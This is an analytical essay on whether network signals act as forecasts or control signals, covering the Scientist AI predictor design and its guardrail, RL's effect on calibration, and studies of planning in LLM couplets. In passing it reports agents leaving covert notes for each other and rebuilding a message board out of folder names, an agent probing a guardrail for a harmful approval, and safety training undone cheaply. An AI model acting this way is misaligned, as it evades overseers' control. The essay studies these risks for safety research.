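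Edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the signal. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could decode spatial information from the activations of BAGEL, a model that handles images and text. But even deleting 16 directions had no effect specific to spatial tasks, because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

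Tiwari and colleagues guarded against such damage by checking that their model still always answered either "True" or "False". When they deleted 16 shared features, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model, which had instructions to deceive, became no more accurate. The deletion seems to have removed support for the answer "True" without making the model honest.

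Compensation leads to the opposite error, making a real cause seem to do nothing. If two heaters share a thermostat and someone unplugs one, the other runs longer and the room hardly cools, although both had been warming it. Networks have redundant pathways too. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers have identified as producing a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. If amnesic probing leaves the output unchanged, the network may still have been using the deleted information.

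### Beliefs also cause behaviour

If an edit avoids all these problems and changes the behaviour, the signal has an effect, but so do beliefs. Someone who thinks it is raining takes an umbrella, and would leave it at home if they thought it was dry. The belief causes the action, but it is still a belief because it ought to change with the weather. Similarly, editing the maze network's cheese channels redirects the mouse, but their activity normally depends on where the cheese is.

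Intervention can therefore show which signals a system uses, but not which of them are predictions and which are control signals. This problem is greatest when the event is the model's own output, because every signal that affects the output then passes the test, whatever its function.

For example, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) takes a model that is about to write "is" and edits its activations in the direction that most increases the score for "are" relative to "is". At the last layer, a word's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Suppose there are two activations, and the weights for "are" exceed those for "is" by 1 and 2. Adding 0.5 to the first activation and 1 to the second raises the score for "are" relative to "is" by 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5.

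A large enough edit of this kind will work regardless of what the activations represented beforehand. Khorasani and colleagues want a reliable way to change a property, so they judge an edit by whether that property changes and unrelated ones stay the same. But a successful edit would not be evidence that the model had been aiming to write "is". At the last layer, the scores give the model's probabilities for the next word. During training, these probabilities are predictions about existing text, and when the model writes, they are used to select the next word.

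### Reaching the altered target by another route

A stronger test changes the signal to specify a different outcome, then obstructs the usual way of reaching that outcome. If the signal is a control signal, the system should work harder or find another way to reach the outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents similarly, roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

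The thermostat passes the test: in the first section's example, with the set point raised to 23 degrees, opening the window increases the heater's share from 11.9 degrees to 21.8, and the room still reaches 22.8. The corridor display fails because, although setting it to 23 may bring in people who warm the room, nobody comes to make up the heat lost when the window opens.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this test with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used probes to read, for each square, whether and from which side the agent would step onto it, and whether the agent would push a box off it. They then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the direction that a probe had learned for "never" to the network's activations at the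 squares of the short route, and another direction to start the agent along the long route.

At the last layer, these edits made the agent solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random directions. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan read by the probe also changed. Elsewhere they show the agent changing its plans when walls appear.

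The stronger test would combine these manipulations by editing the plan toward the long route and then blocking that route with a wall. If the agent detoured around the wall and rejoined the long route, it would be treating the route as a target. If it went back to the short route, the long route was only a means, and the control signal would be whatever keeps the boxes moving to their targets. The researchers would also have to make the edit only once. Bush and colleagues renewed the "never" edits at every step, so their result does not show whether the agent would have kept to the altered plan by itself.

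A belief can pass even this test for some events. If an edit to the cheese channels sends the mouse to an empty corner, the mouse may well go round any wall in its way. The signal then works as a target for the mouse's position, but it is still a description of the cheese's position, since the network does nothing to bring the cheese to the corner. Researchers therefore have to change the world as well as the signal. Moving the cheese changes the cheese channels, but it would not change a set point for the corner.

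Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent chose the best move less often as grids became larger and more cluttered, so an agent might fail to get round an obstacle just because the task is too hard. A fair comparison would check that the agent can get round the same obstacle to the same place when that place is its ordinary goal.

Some tasks also leave no room for a second route. Gemma, for example, could answer Sion's questions only with A or B. In longer texts, a writer can prepare for a later word in many ways. The stricter accounts of planning that *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* cites require an intervention to affect both the later target and the words that lead up to it.

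## The view that training history decides

Interventions test a finished network, usually one signal at a time. Some safety researchers instead look at how the network was trained. On this view, a system is a predictor, however capable, if the effects of its outputs never influenced which version of it training kept. If those effects did have an influence, training may have favoured outputs for what they cause.

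Developers adjust a weather model, for example, to fit past weather. Its forecasts can't change that weather, so no version of the model can score better by influencing it. But when developers adjust a chatbot according to users' ratings, its replies affect those ratings, and flattery may raise them.

This view classifies the whole system by its training history, whereas the function view uses history to determine what each signal is for. Relying on training history is attractive for safety work because developers choose the training process and can rule out some kinds of feedback before the system exists.

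Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most developed version of this idea. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed an AI that explains events and estimates their probability without pursuing goals. People could use it for research, or to check the actions of AI agents they don't fully trust. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. They want a system with as much intelligence as possible, but few available actions and little goal-directedness. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the standard way to fit its observations is not goal-directed,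 but in their account it acquires a preference if its developers artificially give one class double weight.

The central component is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction by LawZero, which is developing the system, gives an example in which the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

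### Training on a fixed record

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The Predictor starts as a random network. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by starting with a broad range of causal explanations of the world and reweighting them by how well they explain a fixed dataset. The training loss is zero only when the Predictor's answers match this target.

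Training is consequence-invariant if the effects of deploying a prediction never influence which predictor the training selects. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. Less obviously, it rules out releasing several saved versions of a predictor for a month and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that version may have done well by affecting events.

The Predictor can still learn about consequences. Training includes questions about what would happen if the system released a particular answer, and it treats that answer as something set from outside, like the do(S) of the first section. It penalises the Predictor for estimating the effects wrongly, but not for having bad effects. If researchers later observe what a released forecast did, they may add those observations to the dataset for a new training run. (Where several forecasts would each come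 true if released, the choice falls to the code around the Predictor, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out.)

The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses swaps of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve the starting probabilities. Applying a swap to a predictor gives a counterpart that treats each future as the original treats its swapped partner. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap, it is equally likely to turn predictor A into predictor B and to turn A's counterpart into B's counterpart. No part of such training can favour a predictor just because it leads to one of two swapped futures rather than the other.

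Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step right equals the system's released forecast for that step, within limits of 25% and 75%. A system could therefore steer the number to +3 by giving a step right a 75% chance when the number is below +3 and a 25% chance when it is above. But a world with left and right swapped everywhere was just as likely in advance. A predictor that treats the two directions symmetrically and gives 75% to a step right at +2 must also give 75% to a step left at −2. It would pull the number toward −3 on the negative side as strongly as toward +3 on the positive side, so it can't bring the number to +3 from every starting point.

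The system could still steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection in general depends on how many such symmetries there are. They require only the training process to have the symmetry, since a half-trained network will break it through ordinary errors. They also say that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the plain ban on feedback still needs work.

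### Separating facts from what people said

A fixed dataset doesn't solve every problem, because most of what people have written is opinion, persuasion or error. The Scientist AI design therefore includes a step called contextualization, which sorts the training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as factual observations. Almost everything else counts as a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time.

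Suppose a company announces that its product is safe. Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI Safety* that the dataset would record only that the company said so. Whether the product is safe becomes a latent variable, which no record states as fact and the Predictor has to infer from all the evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat these claims, while the Predictor would learn more about the people who make them.

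The Predictor also has to learn to answer factual questions in areas where nearly all the data are things people said. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain each record. When the record is that someone claimed x, one of these statements must be "x is true". The Predictor then gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well they help account for the data.

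Bengio and colleagues expect facts to play a large part in the best explanations, because a single fact, such as a chemical compound having some property, can explain reports by many people in many contexts. This is an assumption, and they call for it to be tested. They also specify what contextualization has to achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

### The guardrail

Even a true answer can cause harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor outputs a probability of 55%. Before releasing that figure, the surrounding code, called the scaffold, queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm if the user receives the figure, and the probability if the user doesn't. The first probability is 30%, so the scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

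The 2026 paper measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing the answer would add

ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75

The scaffold withholds any answer that adds at least a chosen threshold amount. This step depends on consequences, but it uses a rule that people wrote and can inspect, and its decisions don't feed back into the Predictor's training.

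Small permitted increases can add up. A threshold of 0.1 lets one answer raise the odds of harm by about 10%. If a hundred answers came close to the limit and their effects accumulated, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold, for example from one in a million to roughly one in 45. Bengio and colleagues therefore also have to assume that the guarded system would be safe enough over its whole deployment even with a Predictor that matched its target perfectly.

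### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The guardrail is only as reliable as the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the designated harm under the posterior by more than a fixed limit. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor.

On this view, serious harm requires many coordinated errors. A predictor that helped an AI system escape human oversight, for example, would have to underestimate the danger in one situation after another. Few random networks would make exactly those errors, and consequence-invariant training provides no signal that would guide the predictor toward them.

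To make this precise, the theorem sorts predictors into bands with similar training loss. In each band, some fraction of the networks that random initialization can produce is dangerous. Let R be the largest of these fractions, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within any band. Then, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous predictor at most once in 1,000 runs. If C were a million, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. The safety case therefore depends on the separate arguments that R and C are small.

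The paper illustrates the argument for R with a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. Suppose that severely harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved messages for each of them, and that one predictor in 100 makes any particular one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A network answers all 10,000 questions with the same weights, so one flaw can affect every answer. If one predictor in 1,000 underestimated the harm of flattery in general, and this alone led it to approve all the messages, its errors would be coordinated without any hidden plan, and at least one predictor in 1,000 would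 be dangerous.

The paper's more detailed bound allows for a version of this problem, because it weakens if harmful errors lie in directions along which predictors can vary a lot with little change in loss. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic error would conflict with other evidence, such as paraphrases and contradictions of the same claim, and they require training to include enough questions about harm. That is a good answer for errors that the data can expose, but for the others, nobody can yet calculate R or C. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding dangerous predictors in a band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

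The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to make the posterior itself steer events. The guarantee is relative to that posterior, which can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers from the theorem's scope: errors caused by limited data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents built around a Predictor. The theorem therefore covers only harmful goals that arise in the Predictor itself.

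### When a language model's forecasts become a policy

Pretraining, the first stage of training for ordinary language models, also meets the criterion. Developers show a network existing text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the word that comes next. The network's probabilities don't affect this text. A next-word probability of 0.7 is therefore a forecast, and further training lowers it if the word follows less than 70% of the time. Fornasiere and colleagues agree that such a model is not goal-directed relative to its training text.

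When the model writes, a program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the model's input. A word with a probability of 0.7 now appears 70% of the time because the model gave it that probability, and there is no independent text to check the forecast against. Sampling makes the forecast also serve as a control signal, much as connecting the motors did in the handshake experiment of Sawada and colleagues. But the weights haven't changed, and no training signal has yet depended on the effects of the model's words.

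Reinforcement learning does introduce such a signal. Suppose that a pretrained model gives continuation A a probability of 0.7 and continuation B a probability of 0.3, and that these figures match how often each follows the same prompt in ordinary text. Developers now give a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A. To keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, they subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If q is the new probability of B and the penalty has a weight of 1, training maximises

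q − [q ln(q / 0.3) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.7)]

The maximum is where

q / (1 − q) = (0.3 / 0.7) × e = 1.165, and therefore q = 0.54

The probability of B has risen from 0.30 to about 0.54, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. B still follows the prompt 30% of the time in ordinary writing, so 0.54 is a less accurate forecast than 0.30. It is a better policy, though, because it earns more reward while staying acceptably close to the old behaviour. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the probability of B would exceed 99.9%.

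The old forecast may still be recoverable. In this example, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by e, so anyone who knew the reward and the penalty could divide by e and get back to 0.3. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum and uses much more complicated rewards, so a researcher usually couldn't do this from the outputs alone. Information about ordinary text can still survive inside a model when its output probabilities no longer reflect it.

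Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. If the answer to some type of question is A 70% of the time, and the model can't tell which cases are which, it earns the most by always answering A. With no penalty, the probability of writing "A" goes to 1, which is the best choice but a badly overconfident forecast. Developers could instead ask the model to state a probability p that the answer is A and penalise the squared error. The expected penalty is

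0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

which is smallest at p = 0.7. The model's tendency to write "70%" is then part of a policy, but the figure it writes is an accurate forecast. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce forecasts as well as damage them, and it matters whether we mean the model's word probabilities or the claims it makes in words.

Two papers provide some evidence of this damage. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions was less than one percentage point before the later stages of training and about seven points after. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a single adjustment, which makes all the probabilities less extreme,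 largely repaired a model's calibration after reinforcement learning. This adjustment works when a model has become too confident in general, but it couldn't restore the original forecast in the example above, where the reward reversed the order of A and B. Both results come from models several generations old, so they are weak evidence about how well current models are calibrated.

### Language models as unusual active inference agents

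*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes the same models in terms of active inference. It compares pretraining to perception, since in both a system revises its model of the world to fit its input. Every word a deployed model writes is a small action, because people publish its text, follow its plans and feed its output into other software.

Kulveit and colleagues considered a lack of feedback the main difference between language models and other active inference agents. An animal that moves its hand sees the result at once, but in 2023 developers trained a new generation of language models about once a year, and most effects of a model's words never reached the next one's training. Kulveit and colleagues expected this difference to shrink as new models learned from text by old ones, as developers trained on users' conversations, and perhaps as models began to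 learn continuously. They predicted that with more and faster feedback, models would become more agentic and learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended this.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan objects that sampling already closes the loop, since a model's own words become its input. Kulveit mostly agrees, but answers that this happens only while the model is running and by default doesn't change its weights. A model may learn something about its situation during a long conversation, but it formed most of its concepts during pretraining, when it wasn't acting.

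A model's outputs can change the data that later models train on without anyone selecting the model for that effect. Suppose a model often recommends a certain café, people post its recommendations, and the next model trains on the posts. The next model will correctly predict more praise for the café, but nobody selected the first model for its ability to spread that praise. Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction between feedback and selection when they allow later training runs to learn from the observed effects of earlier forecasts.

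Since 2023, developers have linked models' outputs to their training more directly. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes three kinds of reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Models learn to reason toward answers that developers can check, to carry out tasks with software tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. In all three, the results of a model's outputs determine which behaviour becomes more likely. The models have become more agentic, as Kulveit and colleagues expected, but reward seems to have caused much of the change that they attributed to prediction error.

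Kulveit suggests that such training fixes some of a model's beliefs, for example about what a helpful assistant would say, much as evolution fixed the expected body temperature in active inference. Filan doubts that these beliefs can be that fundamental, because researchers can undo a large model's safety training for less than a hundred dollars. The training-history view doesn't depend on which of them is right. Training has selected the models for the effects of their outputs, so their origin as text predictors is no longer a reason to call them predictors.

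Lu and Bengio describe a case from 2026 in which the label "predictor" would have been badly misleading. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks that each was supposed to solve alone. The agents found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software service. After the service broke down, OpenAI rebuilt it, and the rebuild erased the notes. The agents then created a new message board by writing messages as folder names. A system that finds another way to the same result when the first one disappears is behaving like a controller, even if it produces every step by choosing a next word.

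### Goals learned from other people's text

A system that was never rewarded for the effects of its outputs can also act like an agent. Bengio points out that people wrote the training text in pursuit of their own goals, so a model that reproduces patterns in the text also reproduces those goals. Suppose a pretrained model receives the first half of a blackmailer's email. An accurate continuation will probably contain a threat. If a program then sends the email, someone receives a real threat, even though training never rewarded the model for getting anyone to pay.

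A deployed system could pursue harmful ends even if its model had only ever learned to predict text. Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent this by itself, because pretraining on fixed text already satisfies the basic ban on feedback from a prediction's consequences.

This is why the Scientist AI design also needs contextualization. The dataset presents the blackmailer's email as something a particular person wrote, and the Predictor judges whether statements are true rather than continuing the email. LawZero argues that the Predictor therefore has no incentive to imitate such text.

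However, Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Predictor would retain all the information needed to predict the next word as an ordinary language model does. One could recover the next-word probabilities by asking how likely the text is to continue with each candidate word. They present this as evidence that the design sacrifices no predictive power, but it also means that someone could repeatedly ask what a skilled manipulator would write next and assemble the answers into a message. Fornasiere and colleagues would limit public users to factual questions and bar questions about how agents behave. This may well work, but part of the protection would then come from restrictions on use, which the training history can't guarantee.

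### A predictor inside an agent

Lu and Bengio give an example in which an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix a security flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with its safety thresholds before going ahead. Nothing in the Predictor's training favours the patch, but the whole system is an agent because it has a goal and chooses actions by their expected results. Similarly, the forward model in state feedback control only predicts where the elbow will be, while the controller that uses it moves the arm.

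A result proved about the Predictor can't simply be applied to the whole system as a safety claim. Bengio and colleagues avoid this mistake by stating that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor isn't, and they leave the safety of such systems to future work. They argue for the design on the grounds that people can read and audit the goals and rules in the scaffold's code, whereas goals that arise in a network's weights are hidden.

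That advantage shrinks if the scaffold itself calls an untrusted AI agent, which the design permits. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An agent that submits 1,000 different harmful plans then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent:

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.63

The theorem offers little reassurance when an agent is searching for a gap in the Predictor. It is an argument that a predictor is unlikely to make many coordinated errors, but the agent needs only one error that matters, and its search can find that error even if the predictor's errors are uncoordinated. Bengio and colleagues place hostile queries outside the theorem's scope. Lu and Bengio recommend combining the Predictor with limits on the agent's permissions, independent checks and human approval, so that one mistaken estimate is not enough to allow a harmful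 action.

### What the objective leaves open inside the network

Training on past data doesn't reward a network for steering the future, but it also doesn't dictate which algorithm the network uses to fit the data. In a discussion of the online essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one reader objects that the essay's examples start with an agent and ask it to predict, whereas developers normally just fit a model to past observations. The reply is that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules.

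The reply is speculative. Being able to plan would help a model predict people who plan, but that doesn't mean the model would choose its own answers for the effects they would have. The theorem can't refute the reply, though. R is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, including the bands of very accurate predictors, so anyone who says that R is small has already assumed that few very accurate predictors are dangerous.

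Bengio and colleagues answer more specifically that hidden goals would have to show up in the statements the Explainer proposes, or else produce a sustained pattern of wrong answers about harm, which would raise the training loss. The probabilities of an explanation's statements feed into the final answer, so the explanation isn't just a story added afterwards. They concede that a network might have beliefs that it can't express in language and that never appear in any explanation. In their view the safety theorem still applies, because such beliefs are dangerous only if they lead to the coordinated errors it covers. The case against hidden goals therefore again depends on the claim that those errors are rare.

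A safe predictor may also contain control signals. To forecast a strong chess player's next move, a network might search for good moves. It would then need some internal state that keeps the search aimed at checkmate as it tries and rejects lines of play. That state would control the search, although the network has no influence on the real game. A probe that read "checkmate in three" from the activations might have found a forecast of the game, a target for the search, or a signal that serves as both, and the training history would be the same in every case.

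Pretraining leaves a similar uncertainty about a language model's own writing. Anticipating the end of a sentence can help a model predict the next word, so the training objective favors representing later words. Such a representation may also shape the words leading up to them, depending on how the network uses it.

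## Do language models plan their later words or merely carry information about them?

A language model's activations often contain information about words it has not written yet. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues recovered several upcoming words from a single internal state. In 2024, Wu and colleagues distinguished two possible explanations. In the first, which they called pre-caching, the model prepares for a later word by computing something that is no use for the next one. In the second, which they called breadcrumbs, the features that help with the next word also happen to help with later ones.

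Suppose a model is writing a story set in a harbour. Its activations represent the harbour because that helps predict the next word, and a probe can use the same activations to predict that a boat will appear two sentences later. The probe might be just as accurate if the activations already represented the boat as a planned word and were influencing the words leading up to it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the activations the probe uses and examine the effect on both the later word and the words before it.

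### The rabbit couplet

In the best-known experiment of this type, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhymes. The study used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites part of a model's computation using simpler features. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

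Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected features for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model ended the line with "green". The same edits had no effect at other positions.

Both "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it", so the rhyme alone doesn't determine which word ends the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature also changed the words before the rhyme, from "a starving" to "a powerful", and each phrase suits the noun that follows it. If the feature had been a forecast that nothing else in the network used, suppressing it would have left the line unchanged.

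In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Most later work uses open models, which anyone can download and alter.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the couplet result into a definition. They speak of latent planning, meaning planning that a model does not write out, when an internal representation of a later word meets two conditions:

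1. It causes the model to write that word, from at least two words away (forward planning).
2. It also causes the model to write earlier words that suit the later one (backward planning).

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". At "Texas" a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the representation probably plays no part in producing "is", which a model can predict without knowing any capitals. This would be forward planning without backward planning. A successful probe doesn't establish either kind of planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably read many of the later numbers from its activations, although the task requires no planning.

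Backward planning resembles control because the signal reaches its outcome through intermediate steps. But the definition doesn't require the signal to persist, so a signal could meet both conditions and still disappear as soon as the text continued in an unexpected way.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen used a task in which one word depends on the next. A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and it can choose "an" reliably only if it has already determined the noun. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an", and tested five models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

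The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy rose with size in the middle two, and the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for the planned noun were often active before the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set those features to zero in examples that a model had answered correctly, the probability of "an" fell. Multiplying the same features by five in the failed examples raised it sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which usually have fewer such features active when they fail. Boosting random active features didn't help.

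Neither edit had much effect where the right article was "a". This is probably because "a" is far more common than "an" in English, so a model will produce it even without information about the noun.

Planning features, such as the one for "accountant", mostly influence the choice of "a" or "an" through other features, including some that promote those words, rather than by adding directly to their scores. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker, and boosting now hurt about as often as it helped.

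A further objection is that "an accountant" may function as a single long word, in which case the model has not planned anything. A second task addresses this by having the model finish sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct verb depends on the number that follows it, and "is 1" is much less likely to function as a single word. The results were similar, and the models with at least 8 billion parameters got the verb right every time. Spanish was harder for the models, which had few planning features for nouns that needed "la". Even the best model chose "la" in at most 60% of those cases.

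However, when Hanna and Ameisen steered models with the planning features, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The noun's features seem able to determine which article a model writes when the sentence already calls for one, but not to make it write an article otherwise.

### An animal that probes could predict

Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that probes could predict features of a model's answer from its activations on the prompt, including which animal would appear in a story, and they described this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They then tested whether a probe could identify which of the four most common animals would appear, using the activations at the end of the prompt.

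For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's activations at the last position into the first, in every layer. If those activations determined the animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared in less than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and most of the time the animal didn't change.

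The patch replaced only one position, so the rest of the prompt could still have carried the relevant information. For example, a story that opens in a garage makes some animals more likely than others, and the model can use the opening again when it reaches the noun. That alone could explain the probe's success.

Backward planning is also unlikely here, because the sentences do little to prepare for the animal. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but a cat or a mouse can also be small and curious, so the model could have written those words without information about which animal would follow. Choosing reliably between "a" and "an", by contrast, requires information about the next word.

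### Do the words before a rhyme prepare for it?

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets than Lindsey and colleagues had. They collected 985 first lines and had Qwen-3 models write a second line for each. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The larger models usually showed little sign of preparing a rhyme when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active. They directed attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions, to the end of the first line, and the heads copied the sound to rhyme with. When Hanna and Ameisen activated these features too soon, most models rhymed more than two words early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

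Hanna and Ameisen also weakened the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed. To test whether these words suited the new rhyme, they cut the last word from both the original and altered lines and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the altered words had not made the new rhyme more likely.

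Maar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the activations at a single position. For example, after a first line about a house of reddish brick, Google's Gemma-2-9B normally favoured a line ending in "enduring every trick", but with steering it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

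Their test of backward planning removes the first line and the last word of the second. The model then receives only something like "Soaring above bathed in golden", with nothing to suggest that it comes from a rhyming poem. If the model still writes "light", the remaining words must have led it to that word. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. In most of them, steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

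The difference between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place when they compared the two versions of the second line. Both push the model toward a certain rhyme regardless of the words in between, so they could easily hide a modest contribution from those words. The test by Maar and colleagues isolates that contribution, but a line can pass it because of its last two or three words. "Bathed in golden" makes "light" almost inevitable, even if the model had not planned a particular ending when it wrote "Soaring above".

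Hanna and Ameisen found some short-range planning of this sort. In the larger Qwen-3 models, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". They also used such features to steer models in ordinary, unrhymed story sentences, and got phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the steered sentences contained the chosen word, made sense up to that point and had a lead-up that suited the word. The couplet results from both groups are therefore compatible with models that prepare only the last few words of a line, which is less planning than Haiku seems to have done for "rabbit".

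### Copying the rhyme word or storing a plan

Where researchers change the signal also matters. Maar and colleagues could steer every model by changing activations at the last word of the first line. But giving "brick" the activations of a word like "pain" is close to changing the prompt. Near the end of the second line, when attention heads copy the rhyme sound from that position, they copy the sound of "pain" instead of "brick". This would change the rhyme even if the model had planned nothing.

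The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the coming line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did far better than one at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight words or word fragments ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhymes were about that far away on average, so the models were carrying information specific to couplets.

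Ma and Rui then used activation patching with pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, copying the line-break activation from the second line into the first switched the rhyme to match the second in 63% of continuations at the best layer, averaged over all pairs. In all the other models the effect was close to zero, even in Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size. Patching the rhyme word itself worked in nearly all of them. The rhyme was thus decodable at the line break in all three families, but only one model made much use of it there.

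The 95% interval for that 63% is wide, from 0.48 to 0.78. Ma and Rui had 100 continuations, which would give an interval of about

0.63 ± 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100) = 0.54 to 0.72

if they were independent. But they came from only five pairs of lines, with 20 continuations each, and the success rate for a single pair ranged from 40% to 90%. The contrast with the other models is too large for this to threaten it, but the exact figure could change a good deal with other couplets.

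In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word changes the rhyme and patching the line break doesn't. Around layer 30 this reverses. Ma and Rui traced the change to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing the output of the top three alone did almost nothing. In a stricter test that changed only what the heads carried along this path, all five together gave the new rhyme in 57% of continuations, about 90% of the full effect (63%). Random sets of heads had no effect.

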